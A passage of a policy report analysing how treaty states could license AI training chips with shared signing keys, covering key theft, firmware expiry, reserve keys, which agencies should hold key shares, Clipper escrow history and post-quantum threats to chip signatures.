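| Forged licences, and firmware that expires every three months | 30 | 14 | 90 days | 134 days |
| Forged licences, and a key with no end date | 30 | 14 | the rest of the chip's life | five years |

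In the third case, the states sign new firmware with a new licence key on day 44. The thief doesn't install it, but the old firmware expires within 90 days. In the fourth case, nothing the states do after day 44 affects a chip whose owner ignores them.

States could also put a new licence key into every firmware version. A stolen key would stop working when its version expired, even if nobody had noticed the theft. This would defeat a thief who got in only once, but not an insider like Walker. The states would have to create a new key every three months, and every honest owner would have to install it on time.

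### Firmware that expires

A clock inside each flexHEG device would track the time until its firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, while serious bugs are still likely, and longer lifetimes for later versions.

The weak point is the power to extend the current firmware version. If one approver's signature were enough, a member state with a stolen licence key could extend the old firmware by itself, without stealing any update shares, and the stolen key would keep working. If an extension needed a majority, a thief who had taken three of five update shares could do the same.

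Device makers could build in a limit on the number of extensions, which no extension signature could change. With three-month versions and at most two extensions, an old licence key would work for at most nine months. The states would have the same nine months to agree on the next version before every device stopped, and a government that wanted concessions could wait until the eighth month. A lower limit would therefore give a thief less time to use a stolen key, but it would also give more bargaining power to a state that refuses to sign.

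A *baseline ruleset* could make expiry less drastic. When a device's current rules expired, it would switch to a permanent, more restrictive set that still allowed small computations and perhaps most uses other than frontier research. Companies could keep running their existing models while governments argued about a new key. Governments might also be more willing to let firmware expire after a suspected theft, since a false alarm would cause less disruption.

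The thief's devices would fall back on the same baseline rules, so those rules would have to prevent large training runs without further help from the states. A device would have to distinguish a small, harmless calculation from one piece of a large run spread over thousands of chips. Aarne and Petrie think baseline rules would be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being confined to them indefinitely.

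Another proposed option is a ratchet, which means rules can only become more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to make updates optional, so that owners install only those they like. That would reassure owners who fear abuse, but it would make revocation useless, since no one relying on a stolen key would choose to install an update that revokes it.

### A reserve key

StJohns recommends that devices trust two keys from the start, an active one and a stand-by. The stand-by key normally signs nothing, so its owners can lock it in a safe or split it among many people. If someone steals the active key, the operator revokes it, switches to the stand-by key and introduces a new stand-by. Recovery is possible as long as at least one trusted key has not been stolen. If thieves have all of them, someone has to update every device by hand.

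A reserve key would suit Petrie's security blocks, since the factory could easily fit a second public key in each block. When a block first received a valid licence signed with the reserve key, it could close an antifuse and permanently reject the active key. After a theft, the states would start signing with the reserve key, without needing a separate revocation message, and chips on daily licences would switch over within about a day.

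The thief would never load a licence that switches chips to a reserve key, so the thief's chips would go on accepting the stolen key. A reserve key lets honest owners keep working and makes their chips useless to the thief if somebody later smuggles them away, but it doesn't stop a secret data center that is already running.

The factory could limit how long a stolen key works by making the keys expire inside the block. Suppose each block has 2,000 antifuses to count licences and contains five public keys. It could accept the first key for licences 1 to 400, the second for 401 to 800, and so on. A thief with the first key could then run a chip only until licence 400, whatever the owner did. With daily licences, that is at most about 13 months. The block would also need a fixed limit on the allowance in each licence, because otherwise the thief could forge one licence large enough for the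 chip's whole life.

All five key pairs would have to exist before the chip left the factory, so the states would have to guard the later ones for years. They would face the same problem with a reserve key, whose shares would need different vaults and equipment from those of the active key. A thief who stole only a quorum of the reserve shares could switch every chip to the reserve key and make the chips reject the states' active key. The states could still sign with their own copies of the reserve shares, but they would have no other key to switch to.

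Storing a reserve key for a long time also carries risks. IANA's 2023 key became unusable in practice before it had signed anything, because its hardware was going out of support. States would have to move a reserve key to new equipment every few years, and each move would take the key's shares out of storage.

### When the states can't trust any signature

If a thief has a quorum of shares for both the update key and the reserve key, no signed message can restore control. The states then have to find the chips and deal with them physically. To know where to look, inspectors could use the register of chips and data centers that Aarne and Petrie propose.

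An inspector could bring a random number to a data center and have each chip sign a report containing that number, the fingerprint of the chip's firmware and the public keys the chip trusts. This works only if fixed hardware produces the report, since a thief's firmware could falsify it. The inspector also needs an accurate list of the chips' own public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors production could publish such a list, so that anyone can compare them.

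Inspectors wouldn't need to test every chip. If 1% of a million registered chips trusted the thief's key, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, because an owner could easily supply 300 chips that didn't trust the key.

Chips that trust the wrong key would have to be scrapped unless the maker had provided a physical way to install new firmware. FlexHEG devices might offer a crude way to scrap them. Petrie and Aarne propose enclosures that destroy the chip if anyone breaks in, for example by discharging large capacitors into it. An inspector could permanently disable a device by forcing it open, without needing a signature from anyone.

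None of this works on chips in an unregistered building. Intelligence agencies might find them, as they have found secret nuclear sites. Otherwise the states can put new keys into new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate, based on work by the research institute Epoch AI, that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. The estimate assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. A treaty that slowed chip production would keep the old chips, and the stolen key, useful for longer.

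## Which agency should hold a state's share?

A treaty would give a key share to a state, but particular officials would have to guard it, and someone would have to decide when they may use it. Published chip designs give little detail about who these people would be. Petrie does not specify the regulator, except to say that it should probably not be a chipmaker, because a chipmaker might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver licences that the regulator has already signed, since delivering them requires no secret.

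An agency that is good at guarding a share may be bad at deciding when to sign with it, and vice versa. The table lists the bodies that the United States, the United Kingdom and China might consider.

| Candidate | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence and communications security | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre | the military and the Ministry of State Security for interception; the State Cryptography Administration for ciphers |
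| Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Export Control Joint Unit | Ministry of Commerce |
| Nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration and the military | Ministry of Defence | Central Military Commission |
| AI testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the standards agency NIST | AI Security Institute | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions |
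| Head of government | the president | the prime minister | the Communist Party leadership |
| New independent body | a commission created by Congress | a body created by Parliament | no close equivalent |

### An agency that also steals keys

The NSA and GCHQ are the obvious choices for guarding a share. Both produce secret keys for their governments and know how to vet custodians and build sealed equipment. Their record is imperfect. The NSA was responsible for the Navy's ciphers during the years of the Walker ring, and in 2013 one of its contractors, Edward Snowden, took a large archive of its documents. But no civilian agency has comparable experience.

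However, both agencies also break into foreign systems. If a government wanted other states' shares, it would probably ask its signals-intelligence agency to steal them. If that agency also held its own state's share, then under a three-of-five rule it would need to steal only two more to license a secret training run without asking anyone outside the agency.

If a different agency held the state's share, the thieves would need its cooperation or a third stolen share. In the earlier example with yearly refreshes, needing three shares instead of two cut the thieves' chance of success over ten years from 13% to 1.2%. The real difference would be smaller, because a spy agency would probably find its own country's share easier to steal than a foreign one.

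The two jobs also conflict when the agency finds a flaw in a security module that several states use. It could repair its own module and say nothing, leaving the others open to attack. Foreign governments have good reason to suspect this. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. They had the machines weakened so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages, and journalists published the full story only in 2020.

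Giving the share to a different agency from the one that steals keys wouldn't stop a determined government, since its leader could order one agency to steal other states' shares and the other to sign with its own. But more people would know about the plan, and any of them might refuse to take part or reveal it. The agency that steals keys is probably the best judge of how someone would steal its own state's share. A sensible compromise would be for its experts to design and test the vault without having the power to use the share, while outside engineers check their work for back doors.

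China already partly separates these jobs. Its State Cryptography Administration oversees the ciphers that protect state secrets but is not the main agency for interception. This may not reassure foreigners much, since the Communist Party directs the agencies that do each job. France also partly separates the jobs by keeping its cybersecurity agency outside its foreign intelligence service.

The NSA also has a growing role in AI policy. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The testing scheme is voluntary, and the order says that the section creating it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, so the NSA would need a new legal basis to sign licences for training runs.

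### An export office that can act within hours

Export-control offices already decide who may buy AI chips, and the US office showed in June 2026 how fast it can act. On June 12, the AI company Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

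The department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is less clear whether export law covers remote use of a model, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a separate bill to extend the law to remote access. Export law fits a treaty share even less well, because an American company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing. The office would need a new statute to license the run.

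Reversing the letter took longer than sending it. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the government allowed a limited set of vetted users to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames this on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks and choosing a proportionate remedy.

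The episode also hurt American credibility. The government said another company had found a dangerous way around the safeguards on Fable 5, while Anthropic said the flaw exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so some observers suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, says the order angered Europeans.

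If a commerce ministry held the share and refused to sign a licence, treaty partners would find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or trade policy. The US Commerce Department and its British counterpart also promote their countries' businesses, and China's Ministry of Commerce used controls on rare-earth exports as leverage in its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. These ministries could still supply useful information about chip owners.

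### Nuclear agencies, AI institutes and leaders

Nuclear agencies have guarded weapons and their codes for decades under a *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone to be alone with either. Their slow, careful methods would suit guarding long-term shares much better than signing licences, which machines have to do automatically.

Nuclear custody also has a serious drawback, because a state that kept its AI share with its nuclear codes might misread a rival's attempt to copy the share as preparation for a nuclear attack. Nuclear agencies also have a stake in AI. The US Department of Energy, which includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, owns some of the world's largest supercomputers and uses them for AI research.

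AI institutes are better placed to judge whether a training run is dangerous, but they have little experience of guarding secrets and little legal power. The American institute belongs to NIST, which was already calling itself a "non-regulatory agency" when it announced its Clipper standard (NIST 1994). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its priorities. British ministers set up their institute without a statute, inside a department that promotes the AI industry. The Chinese association includes institutions that develop AI models themselves.

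A head of government can decide fastest and speaks with the most authority abroad. But leaders' offices are poor places to store keys. General Hugh Shelton, formerly the top US military officer, wrote in his memoir that a card with codes the president needs to order a nuclear strike went missing for months around 2000. When officials came to check it, an aide told them the president had it. A share would be safer in a permanent vault, where the leader could order its use but not carry it around.

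A new independent body could be run by officials with fixed terms and given no duty to help industry or steal secrets. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), only Congress could create and fund such a body in the United States. It would start with no experience of guarding keys, and its independence might not last. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent commissions while they challenged their dismissals in court.

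Established agencies can suffer from a change of government too. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. A new government could dismiss everyone who knows how to open the vault, so a custodian needs written procedures and trained deputies.

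The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

| Candidate | Skill at guarding keys | Legal authority to license | Stake in AI development | Speed | Survival of a change of government | Credibility abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | strongest | little | large, as a user | fast | good | lowest |
| Export control | limited | partial | promotes domestic firms | fast | fair | low |
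| Nuclear weapons | strong | none | large, as a user | slow | good | mixed |
| AI institute | limited | little | moderate | fair | poor | fairly good |
| Head of government | poor | broad | political | fastest | poor | depends on the leader |
| Independent body | none at first | whatever the law grants | smallest | slow to set up | good on paper | best |

No candidate does well in every column, and the candidates rank in nearly opposite order on skill and credibility, the two columns that matter most for a treaty. The choice becomes easier if a state can split its share between agencies.

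### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The United States tried dividing keys between agencies in the 1990s. The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls but was designed to let the government decrypt them for wiretaps. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split into two components. Two *escrow agents* each held one component and were supposed to release it only for lawful wiretaps.

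Each component was as long as the key, and someone with only one component could not have ruled out any possible key. For example, with the four-bit key 1011, one component might be the random number 0110. The other would then be 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first component differ. If the government had instead cut the key into two 40-bit pieces, someone with one piece could have tried all the possibilities for the other, about a trillion. Recovering the key required both components (a two-of-two rule), so losing either would have made the key unrecoverable.

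The escrow agents were NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the government chose them because they could protect sensitive information and still respond quickly to wiretap requests. NIST also set the security standards for unclassified federal computer systems. An investigating agency had to send both agents a written request that named the chip and certified the legal authority for the wiretap. The agents then sent their key components to a special device, which combined them and was supposed to lose its ability to decrypt when the authorization ended.

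So the investigators who wanted a key didn't hold it, and neither custodian could release it alone. But this separation was weak, because both custodians belonged to the executive branch, as did most of the agencies that would ask for keys. One custodian, the Treasury, had its own investigators in the Secret Service and the Customs Service. Critics had questioned whether the government could be independent before it named the custodians. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarizes comments from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, and some said that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent.

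NIST replied that the technical benefits didn't depend on who the agents were. That was true of the encryption, but the objection was about who could get at the keys. Twelve people also questioned the role of the NSA, which had developed the technology and kept the encryption method secret.

The legal basis was also thin. The attorney general could choose the agents, and the Justice Department said the escrow procedures needed no legislation, according to *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994). A later attorney general could presumably have chosen different agents just as easily. By June 1994, a government working group was looking for alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, as NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee.

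The same answers describe a second key, the "family key", which was common to all the chips and let investigators read a chip's serial number. The Justice Department held one component and the FBI held the other. But the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so one attorney general was in charge of both components. Treaty drafters who want two independent agencies should check whether the same official can dismiss the heads of both.

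The scheme seems to have ended for reasons other than theft. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep the strong encryption but defeat the escrow. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, and the receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could find a false block that passed by trying about 65,000 random ones on average. Few people outside the government bought the chips anyway. The administration moved on to other escrow plans within a few years, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2015.

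The escrow system saw too little use to be a tempting target for foreign spies, so its history doesn't show how well two civilian agencies can protect keys from them. It does suggest that splitting a key between agencies won't reassure people who distrust the government as a whole. NIST estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, so even a modest form of divided custody was expensive.

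### Naming an authority in a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each party to designate or establish a *national authority* to deal with the treaty's international organization and the other parties, but lets each party choose the agency. The United States chose the State Department, and the Commerce Department handles much of the work with chemical companies. China's authority is in its industry ministry. Britain's began in the trade department and later moved to departments responsible for energy.

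An AI treaty could use the same approach. Other states would know whom to contact about a suspicious licence, and each government could choose a body that suited its constitution. The convention also requires each party to make its prohibitions part of domestic criminal law. A similar rule for key shares would make it a crime for an official to copy a share or sign without permission, even on a superior's orders.

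States can be slow to pass such laws. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but didn't pass its implementing law until October 1998, and its chemical industry's declarations were about three years late. A key treaty should therefore require the laws to be in force before a state receives its share.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model for deciding who is responsible for a share, but a treaty on AI training would need separate rules about who guards it. A chemical weapons authority collects declarations and arranges inspections, so spies who copied its files would learn commercial secrets but couldn't authorize anything.

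### Who may order an AI shutdown?

In 2026 American politicians are debating which officials may order an AI system to stop. Their bills concern domestic powers over AI companies, not shares of a treaty key, but the drafters have had to decide who gives the order, whom that person must consult and how anyone can challenge the decision.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the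 order.

This procedure lets the government act first and hear objections later, which makes sense for a shutdown because the company can restart the system if the order was a mistake. It would make much less sense for signing a training licence, because cancelling the licence doesn't remove a dangerous model once it exists. A treaty state might therefore let one official pause new signatures quickly, but require several to agree before anyone signs.

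The bill also wouldn't cover much of what treaty licences are meant to control. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would exclude a model still in training. Its definition of a "covered incident" also excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach disclosed two days before the bill's introduction began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

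An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the official with the legal power to order a shutdown may not control any switch. A cloud company, a network operator or the AI developer may control it instead, so the official first has to find out where the incident comes from and whom to contact. The custodian of a treaty share does have the switch, and the law has to ensure that the custodian acts only on a proper decision.

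Whoever decides will also face political pressure. Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause. An agency that signed licences for frontier training would have to explain each one to a sceptical public, while AI companies complained about every delay.

### Splitting the share again at home

In a crisis, an official can easily ignore a law that requires consulting another official, but cryptography can make the second official's agreement necessary. Gustavus Simmons described a way to do this, *compartmented* secret sharing, in the late 1980s. He was a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety and control of American nuclear weapons. Each group has its own threshold, and extra members of one group can't make up for missing members of another. Simmons had in mind treaties between rival powers,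 where neither side should be able to act alone, however many of its own people agree.

Suppose five states each divide their share among three agencies, making fifteen pieces. In a compartmented scheme, signing a licence would require three states, and two of the three agencies in each. If any six pieces were enough instead, two states could sign a licence without a third if each used all three of its agencies.

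In the three-of-five example with the secret 11, State 1's share was 2. It can split that share with the line 2 + 5x, again modulo 17, which gives its three agencies the pieces 7, 12 and 0. Any two agencies can recover the share. For example, the first two can compute it as 2·7 − 12 = 2. In both the threshold-signature and multi-signature designs, the agencies can sign without putting the share back together, and the chips need no changes.

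Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of copying what any one agency holds, the agencies refresh their pieces yearly, and each agency has a 90% chance of being ready to sign within a day. If these chances are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Custody within one state | Chance of losing the share in a year | Chance of being able to sign within a day | Agencies that must refuse to block a signature |
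|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 5% | 90% | 1 |
| Two of two, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 81% | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 97% | 2 |

A two-of-three split makes theft about seven times less likely, because an insider needs an accomplice in another agency. If all five states did this, an outsider's chance of collecting three shares over ten years would fall from 1.2% to about 0.004%. A member state needs only two more shares, and its chance would fall from 13% to 0.3%.

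A shared weakness would reduce these gains, as it would for the states' own shares, and agencies of one government may well vet their staff through the same office. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A spy with such files could look for vulnerable custodians in all three agencies. If a shared weakness had a 1% chance each year of exposing two pieces, the yearly risk would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%.

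The split needn't cause much delay, because the state can sign as soon as the second-fastest agency is ready. If the three take one hour, four hours and a day, the state can sign after four hours. The split would help most with changes that every state must sign. For five states, replacing the single agency in each with a two-of-three split raises the chance that all five are ready within a day from 59% to 87%. A political dispute would delay several agencies at once, so the real improvement would be smaller.

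A key share used for automated licensing is harder to split among a state's agencies. Each licence would need signatures or partial signatures from at least six agency machines instead of three, and every refresh would leave fifteen old pieces to erase instead of five old shares. Splitting a share domestically therefore makes most sense for long-term keys.

### Can a leader still order a signature?

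A two-person rule protects against a rogue officer, but it doesn't necessarily restrain the person at the top. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, even though the officers who carry it out must work in pairs.

A two-of-three split has the same limitation if the leader can dismiss the heads of all three agencies. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Refusals by agency heads might delay signing by hours and attract public attention, but wouldn't prevent the signature.

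To give the agencies a real veto, the law has to put at least two of the three pieces outside the leader's control. But the agencies holding those pieces could then sign without the leader. Many governments would find that unacceptable, because the other states' chips would accept the signature even if the country's own elected government had refused the licence.

Simmons's compartments allow a better rule, under which a signature needs the leader's piece and a piece from either of two independent agencies. Neither the leader alone nor the two agencies together can sign. However, a leader can block every signature, either by refusing to sign or by losing the piece. Being able to refuse adds little to the power most leaders would have anyway, and a sealed backup of the leader's piece could protect against loss.

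Other states would have trouble checking whether a government had really split its share, because a signature from a split share looks the same as one from a whole share. A government could announce a two-of-three rule and secretly keep a complete copy. Observers could at least watch the agencies create their pieces, much as the escrow agents' representatives watched technicians program Clipper chips. A state would have some reason to invite them. If it later said that its share had been stolen, the others would expect it to explain how thieves had reached two agencies at once.

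The United States might use a new licensing commission and a vault that the NSA helped to design but doesn't run. Britain could do something similar with a statutory body and GCHQ's engineers. In China, the State Cryptography Administration could guard one piece and a civilian ministry another, though both would answer to the same leadership. Shares of a per-run key need less protection, so a single licensing office in each country could hold them, with one official on duty who can stop the machine.

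## What happens when a chip outlives its signature algorithm?

Even well-guarded key shares don't protect against an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public key. Every chip contains the public key, so the attacker needs no spy or bribed official, and investigators would find no trace of a break-in. Refreshing the shares wouldn't help, because a refresh leaves the joint key unchanged.

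When the numbers are small, the private key is easy to work out from the public key. Suppose the private key is 11 and the public key is the remainder when 64¹¹ is divided by 103, which is 14. Anyone can recover the private key by trying successive powers of 64 until one leaves 14. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any existing computer could complete. The licensing system is secure only if nobody finds a much faster method while the chips are in use.

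The m-of-n rule adds little protection once the signature algorithm can be broken. The threshold-signature design has only one public key to attack, however many states share the private key. In the multi-signature design, an attacker facing a three-of-five rule has to break three keys, or two if the attacker is one of the five states, which at most triples the work.

The states could also mistake the attack for a theft. A licence forged this way looks the same as one signed with stolen shares, so they might blame one state for a leak that never happened.

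### How close is a quantum computer?

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to do this calculation quickly. In the small example, 14 is the eleventh power of 64, so the product 64ᵃ × 14ᵇ always leaves the same remainder when b goes up by 1 and a goes down by 11. A quantum computer can find this repeating pattern, and so the 11, without trying the possibilities one by one.

Researchers measure the size of a quantum attack in logical qubits, which are error-corrected and each built from many physical qubits, and in Toffoli gates, the operations that take most of the time. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a 2017 estimate for attacking a 256-bit curve was about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. In March, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) reduced this to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, which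 would need fewer than half a million physical qubits. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited an estimate of about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates.

The March team kept its circuits secret and published only a mathematical proof that they had the stated properties. The secrecy did little to slow others down. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that in June an independent group published a construction that needs similar resources for the main step.

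These estimates are for the curve that Bitcoin uses. Petrie's blocks use ECDSA, which works with various curves. One of the most common is P-256, which is the same size as Bitcoin's. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked theorem on the resources needed to attack P-256. A larger curve would delay an attack only a little. The March circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the curve, so the 384-bit curve P-384 would need roughly 1,700.

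No existing quantum computer is close to being able to break a chip's signature key. *Quantum Horizon* puts the largest machines of 2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, with at most 96 logical qubits demonstrated. But estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen much faster than the machines have grown, and an attack on a chip can be slow. A thief may have only minutes to intercept a Bitcoin payment, but a chip's key stays the same for years, so a computer that took months to break it would be enough. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* studies how to split the attack into dozens of shorter runs, so that the computer wouldn't have to keep its quantum state intact for as long.

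### What have AI companies found?

The more immediate danger may come from better mathematics on ordinary computers. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. British officials confirmed an undisclosed finding but saw no immediate threat. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both made such findings.

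Neither the companies nor the NSA has said which algorithms are affected, so cryptographers are looking for clues in the advisory. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory tells operators to look for these curves in their systems but still accepts P-384 and RSA, an older type of signature, as stopgaps. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since officials mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

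Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the new list could just repeat the NSA's earlier guidance, which already named P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. But a day later Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027 its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome will still accept authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which are usually ranked weaker than P-256. Hurst's explanation accounts for the NSA's list but not for Google's choice, so Valsorda is probably right that something is wrong with P-256.

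The cost of an attack is unknown. US agencies say the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat", which would fit an attack that only a few organizations could afford, presumably including the states that a training treaty is meant to restrain. RSA may not be safe for long either. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (also reported in Constantin 2026, *Prince*).

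Another AI result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, matters much less for signatures. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The search for a private key can be written as such a formula, but for a 256-bit curve it might have 100 million variables. An algorithm that took 2 to the power n/log₂ n steps for n variables would disprove the hypothesis, yet it would need 2 to the power of about 3.8 million steps for this formula, while the ordinary attack needs only 2¹²⁸. ECDSA's security never depended on the hypothesis, though the refutation shows that problems can be easier than experts expect.

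### How long do the chips last?

Petrie's estimates assume that a chip needs licences for five years. Petrie and Aarne think it might take one to four years to add new hardware to all leading chip designs. If the work began in January 2027, the chips would appear between 2028 and 2031 and would still need licences until some time between 2033 and 2036.

| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
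| March 15, 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys |
| 2029 | Google's own target for its switch |
| 2030 | US federal deadline for the transition, brought forward from 2035 |
| End of 2031 | Federal deadline for signatures on the most important systems |
| 2033 to 2036 | The chips in this example reach the end of their five years |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives the 2027, 2029 and 2030 dates, except for Chrome's. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* gives the date for signatures. A draft plan that NIST published in 2024 would have allowed P-256 signatures until 2035. These rules might not apply to a treaty's chips, but they show how long the US government is willing to rely on the old algorithms for its own systems. A chip designed now with a P-256 key fixed in its silicon would outlast all of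 these deadlines.

Websites can change much faster. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from authorities affected by Chrome's rule, but nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline. A key in silicon has no expiry date unless the designers build one in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Replacing a broken algorithm in silicon would presumably take about as long.

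### The replacements

NIST has approved two very different families of post-quantum signatures. ML-DSA, the main standard, is based on *lattices*. Its private key is a set of small numbers. To get the public key, the signer multiplies them by a public grid of random numbers and adds small errors. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the private key from the public key, even with a quantum computer, but anyone could do it with school algebra if the errors were left out.

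*Hash-based* signatures rely only on a good hash being infeasible to reverse. In the simplest kind, the signer's key is a set of random numbers, two for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1. The signer publishes the hash of every number. To sign, the signer reveals the number that matches each bit, and anyone can check it against its hash. Each key is safe for only one message. If the signer used the same key to sign both 00 and 11, a forger would have all four numbers and could also sign 01 and 10.

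The LMS and XMSS standards use a more compact version of this method and a tree of hashes to combine many one-time keys into one public key. The signer has to keep count so that it never uses the same one-time key twice. SLH-DSA has so many keys that the signer can choose among them without counting, but its signatures are larger and slower to make.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Number of signatures | Signing by a quorum |
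|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 33 bytes | 64 bytes | no practical limit | separate signatures, or established threshold protocols |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | no practical limit | separate signatures, or new threshold protocols |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | no practical limit | separate signatures |
| LMS, with a tree of height 20 | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes | about a million | separate signatures |
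| XMSS, with a tree of height 20 | 64 bytes | 2,820 bytes | about a million | separate signatures |

The larger signatures are only a nuisance. In Petrie's example, a chip with a thousand blocks needs two thousand licences a day, which would take about 6.6 megabytes with ML-DSA. A single LMS or XMSS tree with a million signatures would last only 46 seconds at the rate Petrie assumes for licences, so it is suitable for firmware updates and certificates but not for licences. Larger, layered trees last longer, but the signer still has to track which keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could make it reuse one.

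Circuit size is a bigger problem for ML-DSA. The algorithm calculates with lists of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long. Storing one list in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors a bit, takes about 35,000 transistors, nearly as many as Petrie's whole security block. A circuit that checks signatures needs several lists, plus the logic to multiply them. If each block became ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. Designers could use fewer blocks or let many blocks share one checking circuit, but either change would mean a physical attacker needs to tamper with fewer places.

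Hash-based signatures seem easier to fit on a chip. Checking one requires only hashing, and compact circuits for SHA-256, a common hash, use roughly 10,000 gates, about the same as the ECDSA circuit that Petrie cites. An LMS signature of this size takes a few thousand hashes to check, so even a slow circuit could do it in milliseconds.

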